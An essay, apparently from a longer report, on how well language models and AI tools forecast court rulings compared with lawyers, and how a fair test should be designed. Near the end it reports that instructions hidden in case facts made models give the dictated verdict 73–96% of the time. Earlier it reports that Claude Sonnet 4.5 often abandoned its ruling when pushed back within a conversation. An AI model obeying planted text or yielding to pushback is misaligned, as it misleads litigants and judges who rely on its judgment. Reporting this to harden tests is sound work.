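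**What oral argument adds.** Without the oral argument data, the model got six fewer cases right. Its lead over always answering "reverse", measured in cases, therefore came entirely from oral argument, the last public event before the ruling. The gain was ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and almost nothing for Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh.

Muzyka also relies mainly on oral argument, listening for friendly questions, because justices rarely help the side they are going to vote against. Muzyka thinks Justice Alito often signals his position clearly, but the model predicted only 67% of Alito's votes correctly, its worst score for any justice. People may notice things in tone and wording that a summary of the questioning leaves out.

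### General models on new cases

Unlike the Experience Model, which needed special training, the models tested in *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) were general-purpose. The study ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued merits case of the 2025 term. Merits cases are those the Court decides after full briefing, as opposed to emergency applications. All four models came out before the term began in October 2025, so without web access they can't have known the rulings, even if the researchers questioned them after the Court had decided.

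The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy. But Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological divisions rather than from analysis of the case.

A program can achieve respectable vote accuracy with no information about a dispute beyond which side conservatives would favour. Suppose it always predicts that the six conservative justices will vote for that side and the three liberal justices against it. When the justices split 6–3 along those lines, the program gets all nine votes right. If the conservative side wins unanimously, the program still gets six of the nine votes right and predicts the correct winner.

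The same program fails when the Court doesn't divide that way, and the four models erred in such cases too. They predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. In the 2024 term, 23 of the 54 cases in Stiglitz's breakdown were unanimous and only nine were 6–3. The Experience Model had a similar tendency, getting 86% of the votes right in the 6–3 cases but only 66% in the 7–2 cases.

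This matters for explanations as well as outcomes. If a model predicts that a case will turn on politics, and the Court instead decides that the challenger had no right to sue, the model's reasons are wrong even if it picked the right winner. In *Justice Alito* (The Volokh Conspiracy, April 2026), Blackman writes that interest has moved from whether the Court affirms or reverses to how it rules. Lawyers need forecasts of how the Court will rule to advise a business on what the ruling will let it do.

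An earlier test by Amit Haim and colleagues, which Stiglitz cites, also prompted general models without extra training. The models got between 76% and 82% of cases right for the 2023 term, slightly below the crowd's 83%. The Court had decided all those cases by the summer of 2024, so any later training data could have included the outcomes. Stillwell and Harrington's choice of term reduces that risk.

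Blackman thinks the matter is settled. The algorithm Blackman built with Katz and Bommarito was about 70% accurate at its peak, and Blackman believes an AI agent asked about a case today would be far more accurate. Blackman ran both the game and the algorithm, so this opinion carries some weight, but it is an impression rather than a measurement. The 2024 term left little room to stand out, since always answering "reverse" was right in 73% of cases and the Experience Model was right in 82%.

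Lawyers have also tried commercial tools on a single pending case. The National Law Review published a test of CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé on *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about whether police may collect the location records of phones near a crime scene. All three tools received the same briefs, argument transcript and prompt, and all predicted a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2.

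The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, although news reports after the argument had suggested that it would side with the police. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) uses the case as an example of a confident but mistaken reading of the justices at argument. The tools predicted the outcome better than the reporters did, though a program with no information would also have answered "reverse". The test's organisers describe it as a demonstration, not a benchmark.

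*The Economist* introduced its own forecasting tool, SCOTUSbot, in the summer of 2025. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited the public to compete against it on some of the 2025 term's main cases, with a closing date of 1 July 2026. No public scoreboard comparing people with the models seems to have followed.

One forecast can be checked. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* reports SCOTUSbot's prediction that the president would lose the birthright citizenship case 8–1. He did lose, but Feldman recalls that a newspaper analysis had rated the administration's chances as extremely low before the argument, so the case was easy to predict.

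Asked about such tools at an event in Alabama, Justice Sotomayor said their success "shows we're way too predictable", according to the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. The results only partly support this. Forecasters do well on cases that split along familiar lines. The Experience Model correctly predicted 90% of the June decisions, which include many of the most controversial, but only six of ten criminal procedure cases.

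### From sixty prominent cases to ordinary litigation

Ordinary courts lack almost everything that makes the Supreme Court convenient for forecasting. The clearest difference is the base rate. U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* records that the federal appeals court for the First Circuit, which covers Puerto Rico and most of New England, decided 572 appeals on the merits in the year to September 2025 and reversed in 14.4% of them. Always answering "reverse" would be wrong about six times in seven. A model trained on the Supreme Court and applied there would default to "reverse", usually the wrong answer, whenever it was unsure.

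Retraining on the appeals court's own cases would fix this, but the model would lose information about who is deciding. The Experience Model was trained on about 9,000 votes, most of them by people who are still on the Court. Appeals courts usually sit in panels of three, and they differ widely in when they announce the panel. Stiglitz reports that the D.C. Circuit names the judges about two months before argument, the Eighth Circuit about one month before, and the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits on the morning of argument. Litigants in those last three courts have to decide whether to settle without knowing the judges.

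Timing is a problem for the rest of the input too. Clients want a forecast when they are deciding whether to sue or appeal, before the other side has filed its brief and long before any hearing. At that stage a forecaster has much less information than the version of the Experience Model that was not given oral argument, which did no better than always giving the same answer. Many ordinary appeals never have an oral argument.

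Ordinary cases should in one respect be easier to predict than Supreme Court cases, because lower courts are bound by precedent and many of their cases have a fairly clear answer. The Supreme Court takes disputes in which precedents or statutes point to different outcomes, and its decisions make law as much as they apply it. A model might therefore score higher in an appeals court than in the Supreme Court. It would need a higher score there to beat a program that always answered "affirm", which would be right more than 80% of the time.

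Forecasters would at least be easier to compare on courts that decide more cases. Distinguishing a forecaster who is right 82% of the time from one who is right 76% of the time takes several hundred cases, which is most of a decade of Supreme Court terms. The First Circuit decides that many appeals in a year. Stiglitz names the federal appeals courts as the next step.

The recent comparisons also leave out lawyers. FantasySCOTUS is open to anyone, and its figures come from a crowd of enthusiasts. The 2002 contest seems to be the last in which recruited legal experts and a model forecast the same pending Supreme Court cases. Those experts made their forecasts before oral argument, which now looks like the most useful evidence. It is still unknown how today's specialist advocates, after hearing the argument, would compare with a current model given the transcript.

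A good score on decided cases would still leave out most of what lawyers advise on. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein theorized that parties tend to settle when one side is clearly going to win, so the disputes that reach judgment are mostly close ones. The Experience Model's forecasts fit this theory fairly well, with few sure losers and an average reversal probability of about 65%. If the theory is right, a forecaster tested on judgments is tested on unusually hard cases, while the clear cases, where a reliable forecast would save a client the most money, settle and leave no decision to check the forecast against.

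## Experiments that give models and judges the same invented case

Researchers who invent a case can fix the legally correct answer in advance. They can also change one feature at a time, such as how likeable a party is, and see whether the ruling changes. This lets them test legal correctness, one of the three things "expert level" can mean, which agreement with a real court does not measure. An invented case also has no published result for a model to remember. But few judges volunteer for experiments, so the human samples are small.

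### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn adapted an appeal from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and gave it to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. A general had supplied an allied force that committed atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding war crimes. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to show that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

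The appeal had four versions. The precedent supplied either supported the conviction or pointed towards reversing it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. The table gives the share of rulings that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

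| Precedent and defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction, sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Supports conviction, unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Points to reversal, sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Points to reversal, unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant 14 times out of 15 and of the sympathetic one 9 times out of 16. The precedent had no clear effect on their decisions. GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent and largely ignored the defendant's character.

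GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 76% of runs when the precedent pointed to reversal, so Posner and Saran's conclusion that it applies precedent correctly is too generous. Upholding wasn't strictly an error, because the tribunal's judges were free to depart from the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards upholding because most real appeals fail. The human figures are also uncertain, since each version of the case had only six to ten judges.

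Among newer models, Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while sympathy influenced Llama 4 Scout. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the signs of sympathy because it read summaries of the longest documents. But those signs appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, and GPT-4o received both in full.

### A car accident and two states' laws

The follow-up uses a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. The judge has to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska, which has no cap.

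Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a fixed rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a flexible standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. The accident always happens in one of the two states and both people always live in the other, so Wyoming and South Dakota courts should reach opposite answers. The experimenters also varied which party deserved sympathy, for instance by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer.

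In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5 25 times on each of the eight versions. It chose the legally correct state in every run, while 52% of the judges chose correctly. Sympathy had no significant effect on the choices of GPT-5 or the judges.

| Court | GPT-5 correct | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (fixed rule) | 100 of 100 | 10 of 13 |
| South Dakota (flexible standard) | 100 of 100 | 22 of 48 |
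| Both | 200 of 200 | 32 of 61 |

Most of the judges had the South Dakota version, and Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one right answer. The legal texts list several factors besides the shared home state, and some let a court consider which state has the better law. If both answers are acceptable in South Dakota, only the Wyoming cases can show who followed the law. The judges were right in 77% of those cases, compared with 52% overall, but only 13 judges had the Wyoming version.

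The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. The 200 runs of GPT-5 are repeated samples from one model, so they measure its consistency and can't substitute for 200 different decision-makers.

Klerman and Spamann's study was already published, so GPT-5's training data could have included it. To check, Posner and Saran gave the model the materials and asked which study they came from. It never named the right one and several times credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

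Of the other models, Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the shared home state, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case.

### Better lawyer or worse judge?

GPT-5 may be the better lawyer, and the judges' written reasons give this some support. In South Dakota, 26 judges departed from the expected answer. Of these, 14 had looked at where the two people lived at the time of the lawsuit, when the driver had moved away, instead of at the time of the accident, as they should have. GPT-4o often made the same mistake, and GPT-5 did not.

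The judges may instead have been weighing something the model ignored. They chose Nebraska law, which would give the victim full compensation, in 42 of the 61 cases, although it was the expected answer in only 33. The file described her injuries in detail, and judges may have thought Kansas's cap on damages unjust. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the experiment. Legal realists, who hold that judges decide partly on moral and practical grounds, would regard such departures as part of what makes law acceptable to the public. With only 61 judges, though, the preference for Nebraska could be due to chance, as Posner and Saran acknowledge.

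Posner and Saran lean towards the second reading. In *Judge AI* they argue that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it ruled much as the students did, and few people would want students to replace judges. This argument is weak because students could be better than judges at applying a precedent in an hour and still be much worse at the rest of the job. GPT-4o also differed from the students in its reasons, since 63% of the students mentioned policy and GPT-4o never did.

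*Silicon Formalism* is more cautious and leaves open whether models that follow the law so strictly are becoming better or worse than human judges.

Posner and Saran's practical advice has changed less. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their first draft, they wrote that AI should support human judgment instead of trying to replicate it. The published *Judge AI* allows that models might settle low-stakes disputes under mechanical rules, provided human judges can review the results. Posner wants a person to decide close cases, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report of an April 2026 lecture.

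### How far a better advocate moves a model

Both experiments tested whether irrelevant facts about the parties affect a ruling. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested the effect of the advocate. They used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so the study treats both outcomes as defensible and has no correct answer to score against.

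Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every appeal. Models in 20 set-ups then acted as judges, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning. They received a summary of the facts and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates. The advocates swapped sides at random, so each should win about half its contests if only the merits count. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from half. If two advocates meet n times and win w₁ and w₂ of the contests, then

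persuadability = |w₁ − w₂| / 2n

An advocate who wins 75 contests out of 100 gives a score of 0.25.

Every model judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the favoured advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. The gap was usually widest when GPT-5.1 argued against GPT-4o. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won 66% to 79% of the time when the judge was a large closed model, and about 90% when it was one version of DeepSeek.

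A low score doesn't always mean independent judgment. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one of the lowest scores at its lowest reasoning setting. But it changed its ruling 58% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, so it was probably close to guessing.

The larger models changed their rulings less often when the order was reversed, 11% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1. Suttle and Lillis attribute most such changes to the order, but the evidence is weak for the best models. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer about 90% of the time. A model that consistent would change its ruling in roughly 10% to 18% of repeated runs even if the order stayed the same.

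Judges should be moved by better arguments, so the question is whether the models respond to legal substance or to style. Substance seems to play some part, because when an advocate model that had seen the real lawyers' arguments faced a copy of itself that had not, the informed version won more often in all eight pairings, though usually by a small margin. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Like the models, both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, but the models ranked GPT-4o's last and neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, barely more than chance.

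How an argument is presented also affects whether a model changes its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided a case without arguments, then received an argument for the other side. With extended reasoning, it switched in 11% of trials when it saw only the new argument, and in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its first answer in the same conversation. A judge who debates a case with a chatbot could therefore get it to agree fairly easily, so its agreement would be weak evidence that the judge is right.

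The study included no human judges, so it can't show whether models are more easily swayed than people. It does limit what we can conclude from GPT-5's perfect record, because models that apply a clear rule consistently may still favour the party with the better advocate when the law is unclear. Legal representation matters most in those appeals.

### A model's own vote and its prediction

A model told to act as a judge gives its own ruling rather than a forecast of another judge's. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told 40 models to pretend to be a justice and choose a side or "neither" in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. They compared the answers with the votes of the 16 justices who served in that period, which were on record for 1,444 of the cases.

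A statistical model placed the justices and the language models on one scale from liberal to conservative, based on who voted with whom. The researchers omitted language models that answered "neither" in more than half the cases from the chart. Every language model on the chart fell to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy. Most language models still agreed about equally often with Republican and Democratic appointees, because so many decisions are unanimous or nearly so.

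The scale is rough, since it puts Justices Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett closer to the centre than Kennedy, a frequent swing vote. The models may also have remembered some famous results, though this would have pulled them towards the majority, not to the left. The study measures agreement and political position, not how often a model picked the winning side. But a model whose votes lean to one side of the Court would tend to miss close cases if a researcher used those votes as forecasts.

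In the car accident experiment, GPT-5 made no legal errors by the experiment's standard, but its rulings would have been poor predictions of what the 61 judges decided. They matched the decisions of 32 judges (52%), while always answering "Nebraska" would have matched 42 (69%).

Asking the model for a prediction doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the war-crimes conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. Those predictions are close to the judges' overall rate of 74%, but they miss the large differences between versions, for which the actual rates ranged from 40% to 100%.

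Posner and Saran think models learn the "official story" of judging from published opinions, which seldom reveal what else influenced the judge. The experiment fits this explanation, since none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Because votes reflect everything that influenced the judge, training on them instead of opinions may help, as it did for the Experience Model in forecasting the US Supreme Court.

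A study that compares models with lawyers therefore has to specify whether it measures legal correctness or prediction, and its prompt has to match that measure. In the 2024 experiment on Indian appeals, GPT-3.5 Turbo was prompted to judge the case, not to predict the outcome, but it lost a mark for prediction if it reached a legally sound result that the Supreme Court of India had rejected.

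## What a fair test would look like

A fair test would give practising lawyers and a current large language model the same papers in the same undecided cases, record their predictions, and wait for the court to rule. None of the studies so far has done all of this, though most of the parts have been done separately. Such a test would measure prediction and could also measure explanations. It couldn't measure legal correctness, which needs invented cases or a panel of lawyers to settle the right answer.

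### Cases that no court has decided

Recording every prediction while a case is pending rules out leakage and memorisation. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* and explain how backtests on past events go wrong.

One weakness of a backtest is that a developer's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and said it had no knowledge of later events. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that month. It may have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October. A researcher who has to use a backtest should still count only rulings issued after the model's release, because its weights normally don't change after that date.

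A backtest also can't safely include web search. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions with known answers. The filters let through enough later information to substantially inflate the forecasting scores. In pending cases, search lets the model copy other people's forecasts. A model that looked up the FantasySCOTUS crowd's predictions could match the crowd without any skill of its own.

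The choice of cases can bias the result too. If researchers take appeals filed in January and stop collecting judgments in December, they get only the appeals the court decided quickly, which may be mostly the hopeless ones. They should list every appeal filed in a fixed period and follow each one until it ends.

### The same papers for lawyers and models

Medvedeva and McBride recommend deciding first who would use a prediction and at what stage, then testing with the information that person would have. Someone about to apply to the European Court of Human Rights has their own account of events and the rulings of their national courts, often in a language other than English. A law firm has the written submissions it has drafted. For a test on appeals, the natural choice is the ruling under appeal, the grounds of appeal and both sides' written arguments. Lawyers and models should both get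 all of these documents, and the judges' names if the parties would know them.

These papers are hard to get in many countries, where researchers may need permission from the court or the parties. Denmark, by contrast, publishes its Supreme Court's cases together with the lower courts' rulings.

Scores will probably be lower than those in the Indian studies. Medvedeva and McBride cite two studies that predicted the European court's decisions from summaries it had published before judgment. In the earlier study, 75% of the predictions were correct. In the later one, 65% to 68% were, depending on the year.

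### Lawyers who do this work

The lawyers should practise in the relevant field and before the court whose judgments they predict. *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, gave each expert questions in their own subfield and asked for an answer, the reasons and a confidence level. A legal test can do the same, for example by giving tax appeals to tax lawyers.

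*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, requires researchers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. For experts, researchers must also report their field and their education or professional experience. They should disclose when all the experts come from one group, as the five Indian annotators did. A legal study should also report each lawyer's years of practice and how often they appear before the court.

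The lawyers should also work under realistic conditions, able to look up the law and take about as long as they would for a paying client. Three lawyers should read each case, so that the researchers can report how much they agree and how accurate their majority vote is. The main comparison can use one of the three lawyers, chosen at random for each case before anyone sees a result.

### Rules before results

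Researchers make many small choices when they score a test, and each can change the result. In earlier studies, one team dropped cases in which a model gave no answer, and another counted ties as wins for the appellant. Kotawala (2026) reports a comparison of two models in which an approximate significance test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave p = 0.054, so the gap was significant at the 0.05 level only under the approximate test.

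Researchers should publish their plan before the first ruling. It should specify the model version, prompt, possible outcomes, main measure and statistical test. It should also say how they will score missing answers. Counting them as wrong is sensible unless the test allows abstention. If the researchers test several models, they need a stricter significance threshold for each, because the best of ten models can look good by luck.

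### How many cases

When a lawyer and a model predict the same cases, the informative cases are those that only one of them gets right. Suppose they both predict 260 appeals:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer right | 198 | 23 |
| Lawyer wrong | 8 | 31 |

The lawyer is right in 221 cases (85%) and the model in 206 (79%). McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for this situation, ignores the 198 and the 31. If b is the number of cases that only the lawyer got right and c the number that only the model got right, then

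χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic here is 15² / 31 = 7.3. If the lawyer and the model were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, so the lawyer's lead is statistically significant.

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the gap and on how often only one of the two is right. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for this. Let δ be the true gap in accuracy and d the share of cases that only one of them gets right. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold,

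N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

If only the lawyer is right in 9% of cases and only the model is right in 3%, then δ is 0.06 and d is 0.12, and the formula gives 254 cases. A slightly more careful version gives 259, so about 260 cases are enough. The exact form of McNemar's test is more conservative and needs about 290.

With the 56 cases of the Indian human baseline, the same lawyer and model would typically differ on about 7 cases, split 5 to 2. The statistic is then 9 / 7 = 1.3, well below the 3.84 needed for significance. A test that small would detect the six-point gap at most about a quarter of the time. Card and colleagues also warn that a small test that does find a significant gap tends to exaggerate its size.

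Even 260 cases may be too few, because that figure assumes that the lawyer and the model are both right or both wrong in 88% of cases. Their results would probably differ more often on papers from before the decision, where the answer is less obvious. If the lawyer alone were right in 18% of cases and the model alone in 12%, the gap would still be six points, but the test would need about 650 cases. A pilot with 50 cases would give a rough idea of whether the number needed is closer to 260 or 650.

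Appeals that raise the same question and go to the same panel tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them carry less information than ten unrelated appeals. Kotawala found that accounting for this kind of grouping raised the number of unresolved rankings on one leaderboard from four to six out of nine.

### "As good as" needs a margin

A finding of no significant difference would not show that the model is as good as a lawyer, because a small test will nearly always produce that result. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim rested on the lack of a significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit on the difference set beforehand.

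Medical researchers address this problem with the non-inferiority trial. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept in the new treatment. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests asking how large an advantage for the established treatment would be enough to reject the new one. The new treatment passes only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference rules out a shortfall larger than the margin.

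The lawyer alone was right on 5 of the same 56 cases, and the model alone on 2. The lawyer leads by 5.4 percentage points, and the interval runs from a 4-point lead for the model to a 14-point lead for the lawyer. With a margin of 5 points, the result is inconclusive.

A tighter margin requires many more cases. If the lawyer and the model are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right in 12% of cases, a 5-point margin needs about 380 cases and a 2-point margin about 2,350. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared models with people at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several, used a 2-point margin. That suits a task with plentiful examples. I think 5 points is more realistic for appeals, though a client with a lot at stake might reasonably want a smaller margin.

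The margin also has to be small compared with the lawyers' own lead over guessing. In drug trials, a widely used guideline caps the margin at half of the established treatment's proven advantage over placebo. The legal equivalent of a placebo is always predicting the more common outcome. In the UK tribunal study, the lawyers beat that baseline by 24 points, so a 5-point margin would be safe. In the Brazilian study, the experts barely beat chance, so a model could match them without being useful, and the researchers should instead test whether the model is better than the experts.

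Unlike in most research, careless work makes a non-inferiority claim easier to reach. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial too weak to detect differences will make two treatments look more alike than they are. Tired lawyers or badly scanned documents would likewise make the model and the lawyers look more alike. If the lawyers don't clearly beat the constant guess, the researchers should not claim that the model is as good as the lawyers.

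Axelsson also points out that if one model scores within 5 points of lawyers and a second scores within 5 points of the first, the second could be nearly 10 points worse than lawyers. Each new model should therefore be compared with lawyers rather than with the previous model.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

Medvedeva and McBride point out that lawyers seldom give a client a plain "win" or "lose", or even a percentage, and that they add caveats, such as that the law may change or the court may not believe the client. A test that forces a yes or no therefore loses part of what a lawyer knows. Asking for a probability keeps more of it, though lawyers would need some practice cases first.

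The Brier score measures the quality of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the appeal succeeded, 0 if it failed), so lower is better. Someone who gives an appeal an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Take ten appeals, seven of which succeed, and three forecasters:

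| Forecaster | What they say | Right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% for every appeal | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Careful | 90% for seven appeals, of which six succeed; 40% for three, of which one succeeds | 8 of 10 | 0.155 |
| Overconfident | 100% and 0% for the same appeals | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |

Because it is overconfident, the third forecaster loses almost all of its advantage over the constant one. The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the appeals do succeed, but it gives a client no information specific to their appeal. Calibration alone is therefore a poor goal, and a fair test should report the constant forecaster's Brier score alongside any other. Paleka and colleagues add that Brier scores give too much weight to questions with a high base rate.

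If the outcomes of many questions depend on one event, a forecaster can gamble by answering all of them as if that event were certain to go one way, and will sometimes rank first by luck. Cases in one US Supreme Court term are linked in this way because their outcomes depend on the leanings of the same nine justices, so a test should cover several terms or several courts.

### Letting both sides decline

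A lawyer can tell a client that a case is too close to call, and a model should have the same option. *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option* tested this on 1,517 Supreme Court of India cases. The model treats each case as a point in a network, linked to the cases that it cites or that cite it. One part predicts the outcome, and another decides whether to answer at all. The researchers set how many cases it should answer:

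| Share of cases answered | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81.9% |
| 80% | 86.0% |
| 70% | 90.6% |
| 60% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 97.6% |

A related version that answered 99% of cases was right 80% of the time. If the model would also have been right on about 80% of all cases, its accuracy on the half it declined would have been only about 62%. It could evidently separate easy cases from hard ones, which is useful in itself.

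The model read the last 512 tokens of each judgment, where the court's reasoning usually is, so the 97.6% does not measure forecasting. The citation links may also leak information, because they work in both directions and a later judgment that cites the test case can pass information back to it. Many of the "easy" cases were probably easy because the judge used firm language near the end of the judgment.

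The 97.6% also can't be fairly compared with the Indian annotators' 94%, because the annotators had to answer every case. In a fair test, lawyers could decline cases too, and the researchers would compare the model's accuracy with the lawyers' when both answer the same share of cases. They should publish which cases each declined, because a model that answers only the obvious ones is little help to a client who already knows the case is strong.

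The same paper describes another way to set the threshold, which is to assign a penalty for declining to answer. If that penalty is a quarter of the penalty for a mistake, the model should in theory decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 25%. With those penalties, it answered 67% of the cases and got 87% of those right. A law firm could choose the penalty for declining to suit its work.

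### Explanations with no names on them

The lawyers who predict the cases should also explain their predictions in perhaps 300 words, and the models should work to the same limit. An editor then removes headings and other formatting that could reveal the author. The raters see the lawyers' and models' explanations mixed together, without being told who wrote which. Because the court hasn't ruled yet, they can't favour explanations that backed the winner. At the end, the raters should guess who wrote each explanation, to check whether the blinding worked.

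Raters should mark each explanation separately on whether it states the law correctly, gets the facts right, gives reasons that support the conclusion and is clear. With a single overall mark, good writing can hide legal errors. Medvedeva and McBride ask that explanations be grounded in law, concern future judgments and be properly checked for soundness. In 2023, they knew of no system that met all three conditions.

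Somebody also has to check that every cited case exists, supports the point and is still good law. The researchers should report how many explanations contain at least one false citation, because a single one can get a lawyer into trouble and an average would hide it. After the ruling, they can also check whether the explanation identified the ground on which the court decided.

Five raters, with a trial round to find gaps in the marking rules, would be much safer than three. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, three legal experts marked 50 answers blind, and their marks correlated at 0.70 on average. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners marked the same essays, and agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, depending on which examiner the researchers left out. Most of the disagreement came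 from three answers on a point that the marking rules didn't cover.

The number of explanations matters as much. According to Card and colleagues, when people's true preference between two systems is 65% to 35%, a sample of 100 detects it more than 80% of the time and a sample of 25 about 30% of the time. Two of the Indian studies had 25 explanations for each model or input.

The evidence is mixed on whether models can do the marking. In *LEXam*, a group of models marked closer to the experts' average than any of the three experts did. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found the opposite with answers to a Polish exam for members of a public appeal board. GPT-4o's marks for the best and worst answers were only 5 points apart, while the human jury put 29 points between GPT-4.1's answer and the same worst answer. GPT-4o's marks were especially generous for legal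 provisions and logic, which matter most here. Models could save time on later rounds of marking, but only after lawyers have marked enough of the same kind of text to check them.

### Changing the decisive fact

To test faithfulness, the researchers change a fact that should decide the case and see whether the prediction and the reasons both follow.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, did this with Chinese criminal cases. They built 11,478 pairs of nearly identical cases, covering 261 charges. One decisive condition differs within each pair, so the facts establish the charge in only one of the two cases. A model passes only if it gets both right, because scoring just the innocent version would reward a model that acquits everyone. In one existing method, a model acting as defence counsel challenges the case for guilt. This reduced wrongful guilty verdicts by the model GLM-4-9B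 to 8%, but it also rejected 56% of the charges that the facts supported.

In the same study, models fine-tuned on thousands of these pairs scored about 99% on new pairs. But on cases from other sources with too little evidence for a conviction, they still found the charge established 94% to 97% of the time. They had probably learned how the researchers edit a case. In a fair test, lawyers should therefore edit the cases, and the models should never have trained on anything similar.

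Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open models by changing the law while keeping the facts the same. For example, they asked whether a set of facts violated one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, then whether the same facts violated an unrelated article. The models nearly always named the article they had been asked about, but they changed their verdict in only 30% to 77% of cases on the European and US Supreme Court tasks.

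Some of those unchanged verdicts were right, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also ran cases in which the correct answers for the two articles differ. They also reworded the question without changing its meaning, which is a useful control because unstable verdicts would otherwise look like responses to the change of article. On one pair of articles, rewording alone changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts, while changing the article changed 31% to 59%.

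They also hid a sentence in the case facts telling the model which verdict to give, and five models followed the instruction 73% to 96% of the time. A litigant could do the same in a test that uses the parties' own documents, so the organisers should search the files for such text.

The test should also check whether facts that ought not to matter change the model's answer. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) replaces details such as a party's gender in real case documents, which should leave the model's judgment unchanged. Each case would then have four versions: the original, one with a decisive fact changed, one with an irrelevant fact changed and one reworded. Three lawyers should agree beforehand on how the decisive change should affect the outcome, because no court will rule on the edited case. Lawyers can take this part of the test too, as long as nobody reads two versions of the same case.

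### Cost and objections

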